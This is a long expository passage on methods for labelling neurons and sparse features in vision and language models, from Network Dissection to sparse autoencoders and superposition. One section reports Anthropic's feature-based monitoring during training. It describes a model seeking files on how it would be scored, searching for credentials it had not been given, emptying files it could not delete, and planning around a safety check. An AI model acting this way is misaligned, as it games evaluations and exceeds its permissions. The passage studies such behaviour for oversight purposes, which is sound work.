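The threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a channel's active region and the regions marked "lamp" each cover 1,000 squares, and they share 77. The score is 77/1,923, or 0.04, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of its strong activity falls on other things. But the overlap is far above chance. If lamps cover 0.5% of the pictures, a channel unrelated to lamps would share only about 5 squares with them.

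To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 pictures per channel, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last of five layers in a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because the list of possible automatic labels had too few words for what early layers respond to. These figures cover only channels for which people had already agreed on a label, and only those channels' strongest activity.

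Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its dataset. A channel that responds to something not labelled in the dataset will score badly or get the nearest available label. For example, a person had labelled one channel "horizontal lines", but the method labelled it "crosswalk".

Some matches might be luck, since there are more than a thousand concepts to choose from. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of the last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together carried exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If most matches were luck, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original channels.

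Some units respond to things that no single entry on the list describes. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed compositional explanations, logical formulas such as "water OR river". Their program starts with the concepts that best match a unit, joins them to others with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the few best formulas and repeats, up to a set length. For example, a unit might be active on 100 image patches, of which 40 show water and 40 show a river. If each concept covers 60 patches in total and no patch shows both, either concept alone scores 40/120, or 0.33, while "water OR river" scores 80/140, or 0.57.

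Bykov and colleagues' method, INVERT, uses the same kind of search but needs only a list of what each picture shows, without marked regions. It scores a formula by the chance that a random picture that fits it activates the unit more than a random picture that doesn't. This number, the AUC, is 1 if the unit separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

Longer formulas let Bykov and colleagues trade accuracy for coverage. For one neuron, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the pictures. When they required a label to cover at least 1%, the best formula combined public transport and motor vehicles but left out cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82.

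INVERT also includes a significance test, which estimates how likely a difference this large would be if the unit had no connection to the concept. One poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels for the same neuron had p-values below 0.005. The test rules out some flukes, but even a weak association can be highly significant in a sample of 50,000 pictures, as with Neurosynth's Z-scores.

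The best evidence for INVERT comes from neurons whose correct label is known. An image classifier's training assigns each output neuron one class, such as a breed of dog. Bykov and colleagues ran INVERT on three classifiers with 1,000 output neurons each, and it found the right class for 73%, 82% and 87% of them. Network Dissection found it for 19% or 20%. These neurons are probably easier to label than most, since each is trained to detect a single class and that class is among the candidate labels.

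### Writing labels in plain language

Labels chosen from a fixed list are limited to what someone thought to include, so Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions in people's own words. For each of about 20,000 units in seven vision networks, they took the 15 pictures that activated the unit most, highlighted the active regions, and asked three people what the regions had in common.

They used the 60,000 answers to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would give that description for any unit at all. Their method, MILAN, looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

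log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Subtracting the second term penalises labels that are accurate but generic. For example, people described one unit as "text", although it responded specifically to text on screens. If 10% of people would say "text" for this unit and 5% would say it for a random unit, the ratio is 2. If 6% would say "text on screens" for this unit and only 0.05% for a random one, the ratio is 120, so MILAN scores the longer label higher. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues gave the second term a fifth of its full weight, because it also penalised common words such as "the" and led to awkward English.

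For four networks left out of its training, MILAN produced labels more similar to people's descriptions than Network Dissection did (scores of 0.31 to 0.38 against 0.21 to 0.25). It also made some odd mistakes, such as labelling brass instruments "noodle dishes". But MILAN's labels and people's descriptions are both based only on the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, so their agreement is weak evidence about when the unit fires on other pictures.

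OpenAI's 2023 procedure for language models, described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), directly tests how well a label predicts a neuron's activations. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and had GPT-4 label a neuron based on the 20 texts that activated it most. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the label and a text without its activations, and estimated how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. For a neuron labelled "dogs", it should give "spaniel" a high number and "the" a low one. The explanation score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

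Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, even on a mix of texts that included the neuron's top-activating examples. The labels also scored worse on larger models. Huang and colleagues later found high error rates even among the highest-scoring labels.

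The labels' poor results support the practice of scoring them. A person who read the same twenty texts could probably have found a plausible label for many of these neurons, and without the simulation nobody would have known how little the label predicted. A bad score can also lead to a better label. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, then revise the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

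The same approach works on brain scans. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a 2023 method for labelling anything that turns text into a number, such as a neuron or a point in the brain of someone processing language. A language model summarises the short phrases that produce the highest responses, then writes new text to fit the summary. The summary's score is how much higher the response is to this new text than to unrelated text.

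SASC recovered 88% of the correct labels when researchers tested it on artificial units whose labels were known. This fell to about 67% when they added heavy noise or restricted the phrases it could draw on. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures are somewhat high, because the phrases came from the same data as the correct labels. On real brain scans, SASC's labels scored much lower than its labels for the early layers of BERT, a language model, but about as well as its labels for BERT's middle layers.

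### Labels by the million

Language models have since made it cheap to label whole collections of sparse features. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they showed the openly available Llama 3.1 70B 40 short passages, marked the words that activated the feature, and had the model write a label. They estimate that a million labels would cost $200. EleutherAI, the research group behind most of this work, had earlier estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods.

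Scoring had taken the most compute, because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues gave the scoring model simpler tasks. In detection, it uses the label to predict whether a whole passage would activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. These scores agreed with people's ratings about as well as simulation scores did, with correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, compared with 0.60 for simulation.

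In their main comparisons, they scored each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would give about 0.5. Some of the labels that they print for words in one ordinary sentence show the range of results:

| Label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "Adjectives describing a person's expertise or proficiency" | 0.88 | 0.83 |
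| "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts" | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The third label covers almost any noun, so it rules out very little, and its scores are not far above chance. Klein's objection to vague descriptions of brain regions is harder to apply when nobody scores the descriptions. However, half of the test passages activated the feature, while Paulo and colleagues put the share in ordinary text at under 0.01%. A label could therefore score well on this test and still often predict firing where the feature is inactive.

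They also tested the habit of labelling a feature from its top examples. Labels based on only the most activating passages were concise and good at excluding passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels based on passages from across the whole range caught more of these, though some were too broad to be useful. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had scored the labels only on the strongest activations.

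### Labels that lead to new tests

All of these methods except OpenAI's revisions write a label once and then score it. Newer systems for vision networks treat the first label as a starting point. MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht also describe, gives a language model tools to find the pictures that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit them and record the results, so it can run a series of experiments. On artificial neurons with known labels, people clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to those written by other people.

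*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten class names from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Five are the classes that activate the neuron most, and the other five are random. A language model reads the names and their scores and proposes a new label. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them is the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and *LINE* keeps the label with the highest score. One neuron's early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", but pictures of "weightlifting" activated it more. For 25% of neurons, on average, the final label was one the language model had proposed.

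On newly generated pictures, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for INVERT and 0.84 for the best of the older methods tested. LINE had an advantage because the same image generator made the pictures for the search and for the test, but it still did best when the researchers used a different generator for the search. They also edited real photographs to remove the labelled object. When they removed the volcano, the "volcano" neuron's activation fell almost to zero. Some of these edits failed or left artefacts, so the researchers couldn't always tell whether the label or the edited picture was at fault.

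The labels predicted activations much less well across ordinary pictures. Zaigrajew and colleagues had another model rate how well each picture matched a neuron's label. The ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with the neuron's activations, the highest of the four methods. Poor ratings may explain part of this, but a label can clearly distinguish pictures that strongly activate a neuron without accounting for most of the variation in its activity.

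### How laboratories use labels

AI companies now use labels to look for problems in their own models. In its February 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic listed sparse features among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. Its April report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a system for monitoring the model during training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and recorded how strongly they fired on samples of the model's work. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set.

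A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People read the transcripts in the most worrying groups. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature had fired while the model searched its computer for files on how its task would be scored and eventually found them.

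The sorting and reading are essential. Suppose one transcript in a thousand involves real manipulation, and the others resemble the comparison set. The feature flags about ten transcripts in every thousand, and at most one of those is a real case. The label's reverse probability is too low for it to serve as proof, but it still reduces the number of transcripts to check from a thousand to ten. The modest version of the view is most convincing in cases like this, because people can check the behaviour without trusting the label.

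Anthropic also used labels to choose which features to test by steering (artificially raising or lowering a feature's activity). One feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. When the researchers moderately amplified the feature, the model searched less and refused more often. They suggest that the feature encodes both the risky act and something bad about it. The label helped them find a feature that affected the behaviour, but most people would have expected amplifying it to have the opposite effect.

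Some of Anthropic's conclusions need the strong version. In one training task, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it decided to empty them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic inferred that the model represented what it was doing as morally wrong. This is a reverse inference. Reading a transcript can show whether the model searched for scoring files, but not whether this inference is correct.

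Anthropic interpreted another case more carefully. Features for policy violations and secrecy fired as the model planned a way around a safety check, but a second tool, which turns activations into written summaries, produced text suggesting that the model considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around the check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. It warns that the second tool's summaries can contain made-up details.

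Ordinary neurons can be useful in the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in openly available language models by their top-activating passages, their automatic labels and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. This is good evidence that the selection method works, but labels were only one part of it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron whose automatic label doesn't mention John, even though the neuron adds "John" to the output both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

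Some researchers now make much stronger claims for neurons. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can understand most neurons directly, even in the largest models. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of an early image classifier, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% are in a version with ordinary design improvements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, concludes that neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe briefly. The paper tests its descriptions by detection, by simulation and by writing new inputs.

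Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts, who worked on Huang and colleagues' audit, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have accurate labels, because a list of labels doesn't explain how the neurons interact.

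### The inputs nobody sampled

A label based on activations is reliable only if the sampled inputs cover the cases that matter. Paulo and colleagues found that even 10 million tokens can leave large gaps. They studied Google's openly available Gemma 2 9B model using a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never fired on their sample. This fell to 5% when they used passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, and to 1% when they kept the shorter passages but used text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

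A silent feature is easy to notice because it has no examples to label. A unit that fires on both common text and some rare kind of text is harder to catch, since its label will describe only the common text and may still score well. If the rare text makes up one passage in ten million, a sample of ten million passages would contain none of it more than a third of the time.

For many purposes this hardly matters. Paulo and colleagues found that their average scores changed little when they took passages from a different dataset, so labels of this kind seem fairly robust for ordinary text. But OpenAI hopes to eventually use such methods to detect safety problems in its largest models, and the behaviour it most wants to find may occur only in situations that are rare or absent in the sample.

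## The case that single neurons are the wrong thing to label

Many researchers think that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and that testing more inputs would only reveal the mixture. If they are right, no short label can accurately describe most neurons, and the remedy is to find other units that each respond to one concept. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) take this view in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks don't naturally divide into the parts their designers gave them, such as neurons.

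### Neurons that mix concepts

The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody has found a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain this. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

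Evidence that mixing is common goes back more than a decade. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The essay also describes *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which found many polysemantic neurons in a family of language models, and found that a small group of these neurons could together pick out a concept cleanly.

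Something similar happens in brains. Hu and colleagues describe a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode an aspect of a task after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for it.

In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, though, individual channels matched far more concepts than random mixtures of channels did. This casts doubt on the claim that neurons are no better than random combinations, even if they weren't the best possible units in that network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many layers apply a non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero, to each neuron separately. This distinguishes neurons from other combinations and may make concepts more likely to line up with them, but doesn't guarantee it.

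### What mixing does to a label

Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of passages about dogs, 90% of passages about tax law and 90% of passages in Korean, and on nothing else. Each concept appears in 500 of 100,000 passages, and no passage contains two of them. The neuron then fires 1,350 times, 450 of them on dogs, so the label "dogs" has a forward probability of 90% but a reverse probability of only one third. As with the dog unit, the reverse probability depends on base rates. If the corpus contained ten times as many Korean passages, the reverse probability for "dogs" would fall to about 8%.

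The top-activating examples may not show the mixture either. If the neuron's activation often reaches 10 on dog passages but never exceeds 6 on the others, all twenty top examples will be about dogs. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept until someone looks at their weaker activations.

One response is to keep labelling single neurons but write longer labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to sort a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, label each group, and revise the labels based on how the neuron responds. These labels predicted activations significantly better than labels written in one pass. If labels are judged by how well they predict activations, "dogs, tax law or Korean text" would be an excellent label for the neuron above.

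But a researcher who sees that neuron fire still has only a one-in-three chance of guessing which concept is present. Later layers of the network can often distinguish the concepts because they receive input from many neurons at once. If a second neuron fires on dogs, chess and recipes, the two firing together indicate dogs. Gurnee and colleagues' result suggests that real models hold information in roughly this form. If so, the label "dogs" fits a combination of neurons best, and a list of everything each neuron responds to would not show which combinations matter.

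### Storing three concepts in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain mixing with the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A layer's activations for one input are a list of numbers, one per neuron. For a layer with two neurons, the list can be drawn as a point on a plane, and an arrow from zero to that point gives a direction. If each concept has its own direction, the layer can represent several concepts at once by adding their arrows.

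Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows fit if they are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax law | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Korean text | −1 | 0 |

Activations in this example can be negative. Neuron 1 is above zero for both dogs and tax law, so it is polysemantic. A later layer can still tell the three concepts apart. To measure how much of a concept is present, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that concept's row and adds the results. On a dog passage, the reading for dogs is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1. The readings for tax law and Korean text are both −0.5, so replacing negative readings with zero leaves only the reading for dogs.

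The scheme gives wrong readings when concepts occur together. A passage about the tax treatment of guide dogs adds the first two arrows, which gives activations of 1 and 0. The readings for dogs and tax law are then 0.5 each, half of what they should be. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel and both activations are 0. This error is called interference, and it arises because the directions are not perpendicular.

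Interference causes little error if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each of the three concepts appears independently in one passage in a hundred. Only about 1% of the passages that contain any of them contain more than one. The average squared error, summed over the three readings, is then about 0.00015 per passage. If the network instead gave dogs and tax law a neuron each and ignored Korean text, its squared error would be 1 on every Korean passage, or 0.01 on average. That is more than sixty times as much. But if each concept appeared in half of all passages, the overlapping arrows would produce an average error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for ignoring Korean.

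Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in small networks trained on artificial data. In one setup, a network had two dimensions in which to store five concepts. When every concept was usually present in the data, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare and equally important, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so one concept on its own produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A later neuron can remove this by subtracting a small constant before replacing negative numbers with zero.

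Layers in real networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. Superposition is therefore a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons in large models. But Elhage and colleagues showed it only in tiny models, and they say it is very unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks.

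Training can also favour polysemantic neurons when no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each of which determines the next word. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts A's word perfectly, but in the other contexts it can only narrow the next word to three equally likely options. Its average loss (a measure of prediction error) is 3/4 × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, there are always two equally likely options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues cite this effect to explain why neurons were still polysemantic in networks they had trained to have very few neurons active at a time.

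### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, a researcher needs some way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. Sparse autoencoders do this by rewriting each list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, which researchers call a dictionary. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates

f(x) = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

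where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d are learned in training, which minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer.

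The three-concept example shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder could rebuild the activations for dogs from two features, one aligned with each neuron, but the penalty would be 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 (before multiplying by λ). With a single feature pointing in the dogs direction, the penalty is only 1. Since most passages contain at most one of the three concepts, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has a feature for each concept.

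The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always occur together in the activations, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. If every picture of a curve showed a clock, for instance, an autoencoder could not learn separate features for clocks and curves.

### The original evidence for sparse features

Bricken and colleagues published the best-known early results in October 2023, using a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), from a separate group, had applied the same approach to deeper models a few weeks earlier.

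One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, so a unit that was easy to interpret only at its highest activations would score badly. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the unit.

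Automated tests supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's Claude wrote labels for features and neurons, then used each label to judge whether the unit made a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Neuron labels would have missed the Arabic-script feature discussed earlier, which draws on at least 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity matches it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues searched the top twenty examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one such example, for a single neuron.

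These results were strong evidence that sparse features were better units than neurons in that model. However, one of the paper's authors did all the ratings, and the comparisons left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost 21% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, so even perfect labels for every feature would not have described everything the layer did. The contrast with neurons may also be smaller in newer models, if Cammarata is right about how easy their neurons are to understand.

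### Dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse features are easier to label than neurons, but they aren't necessarily the network's own units. Bricken and colleagues took no official position on this, but they conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. They had seen features split as a dictionary grows. With 512 features, one covered all text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

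If dictionaries only ever split in this way, a larger one would describe the same features in more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be broken into smaller ones).

They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, then moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. If adding a feature improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, the smaller autoencoder had been missing that information. They sorted most features by a quicker rule, which counted a feature as new if the cosine between its direction and every direction in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this rule, 657 of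 the 1,536 features in one autoencoder had no counterpart in the autoencoder half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest features in the smaller autoencoder was only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries also combined concepts that smaller ones had kept apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features needs two, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for every pairing and use only one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the combined feature even if the network stores colour and shape separately. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular arrows of length 1, their sum has a length of about 1.41, so the penalty is about 1.41 for one "blue square" feature and 2 for the two separate features. The combined feature would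 be easy to label, and the label would predict its activations well, but the combination would come from the autoencoder's training and not from the network.

Leask and colleagues checked for combinations in a real model by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. An "Albert Einstein" feature broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the simpler directions captured only 55% of the variation in the original ones, so the parts left out much of what distinguished the features.

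The label "Albert Einstein" could still accurately describe its feature, but we can't tell from it whether the network has a unit for Einstein or represents him by combining "scientist", "famous" and "German", because the answer changes with the size of the dictionary.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. If sparse features were the network's own units, autoencoders trained with different seeds should learn mostly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds.

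Bricken and colleagues had found more agreement when they compared features from two separately trained copies of their one-layer model. The typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the other copy, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But a typical correlation can be high even when many features have no good match.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later ran a much larger experiment to see which features reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They classed 52.2% of features as stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and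 9.8% as unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%.

The agreement was much higher than in Paulo and Belrose's main example, but the model was different and the dictionary was an eighth of the size. The type of autoencoder matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of applying a penalty. With the penalty version described above, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the reconstruction explained 83% of the variation in activations instead of 89%. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features in the TopK autoencoders were still unstable.

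The unstable features were also less important. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features' automatic labels tended to describe surface details, and 39% of them contained "substring", compared with 11% of labels for stable features. Given only the label, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable.

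Gerasimov and colleagues then found that although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, the subspace they spanned (all the points that can be reached by combining their directions) was similar from run to run. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread through the whole space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered nearly all of the eighty whatever the seed. Those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a crowded plane can be divided up in many ways and different seeds led to different divisions.

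This is a good explanation of how features can be unstable without being noise, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared subspace was also large, with 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions by their measure, so we can infer fairly little from its reproducibility about which concepts it contains.

Stability can't prove that a feature is the network's own unit, either. If the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", it will do so with every seed. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are more useful as a warning that labels can be plausible and score well even when their features don't reappear. The group even got high-scoring labels from a GPT-2 with random weights, where hardly any features were stable.

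### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some researchers conclude that single directions are the wrong units too. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that many concepts vary along a continuous range, which a sparse autoencoder has to cut into pieces. They group directions into blocks that switch on or off together, so one block can represent a whole range. On artificial data built from known shapes such as circles and spheres, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a TopK autoencoder's best match recovered about 53%. Concepts in real image networks typically needed two to four dimensions.

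Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve neurons in InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at particular angles. According to them, all of these neurons read from one continuous structure that represents curves in general. If so, each neuron corresponds to only part of that structure, and no single neuron is the "real" unit.

A block doesn't fit the usual definition of a unit, because it gives several numbers per input. The overall size of its activity indicates whether the concept is present, and the individual numbers indicate which version. A label such as "curves" names the concept but not the version. Fel and colleagues found, for example, that different positions within one block corresponded to a rabbit's eyes and nose.

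### Whether a useful decomposition has to be unique

Defenders of sparse features can accept nearly all of these findings. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A decomposition can be useful even if it is not the only possible one, just as postcodes help deliver letters even though their boundaries could have been drawn differently.

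This reply is convincing for labels used to predict or detect something. If a sparse feature fires on 90% of dog passages and almost nowhere else, it is a good dog detector, even if no other seed would have produced it. Researchers can also reduce the dependence on seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, by pooling features from several runs and keeping the ones that reappeared most often. Whether a sparse feature's label holds up on new text is a separate question that has to be tested for each feature.

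The reply is weaker when someone draws a conclusion from a missing feature. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a "deception" feature and doesn't find one has learned little about the model, since a dictionary of 768 features had no feature for "make sure" while one of 1,536 did. The reply also doesn't help with the claim that the network itself treats Einstein, or a blue square, as a single thing.

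Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, and note that single neurons are sometimes the right choice. In some networks, changing the activity of individual labelled neurons has changed the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues note that there is the same kind of evidence for sparse features. An autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations, not from what later layers do with them, so if changing a feature alters the output in the way expected from its label, that match can't be a product of the autoencoder's training.

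## The case that a label needs evidence of use

Finding better units would not show what the network does with them. On a third view of labels, activity that correlates with dogs carries information about dogs, but a network represents dogs only if later computation uses that activity as a sign of dogs.

Suppose a unit fires on every passage about dogs and on nothing else, but all its outgoing weights are zero. The label "dogs" predicts its activations perfectly, yet removing the unit would never change the output. In a less extreme case, later layers might use the unit only as a sign of informal writing, to predict informal spelling, because people who write about their dogs often write casually.

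Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to the idea of a causal mechanism. They write that the term, in its strictest sense, excludes research that only correlates activity with particular inputs and outputs. They add that language researchers had already argued about correlation and causation in several older methods, and that the same criticism applies to sparse autoencoders. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise argue that critics of interpretability raise problems cognitive neuroscientists have faced before, and propose a framework based on that experience.

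### Encoded and used information

Researchers often test whether a layer encodes something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the layer's activations. An accurate probe, like a label based on activations, shows only that the information is there. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require, and another in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of an object from activity across much of a viewer's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the viewer will categorise it.

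### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned the distinction between encoded and used information into criteria that researchers can test on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as elements that many philosophical theories share, not as a strict definition.

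The first criterion requires only a successful probe. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information. If subjects are singular half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural.

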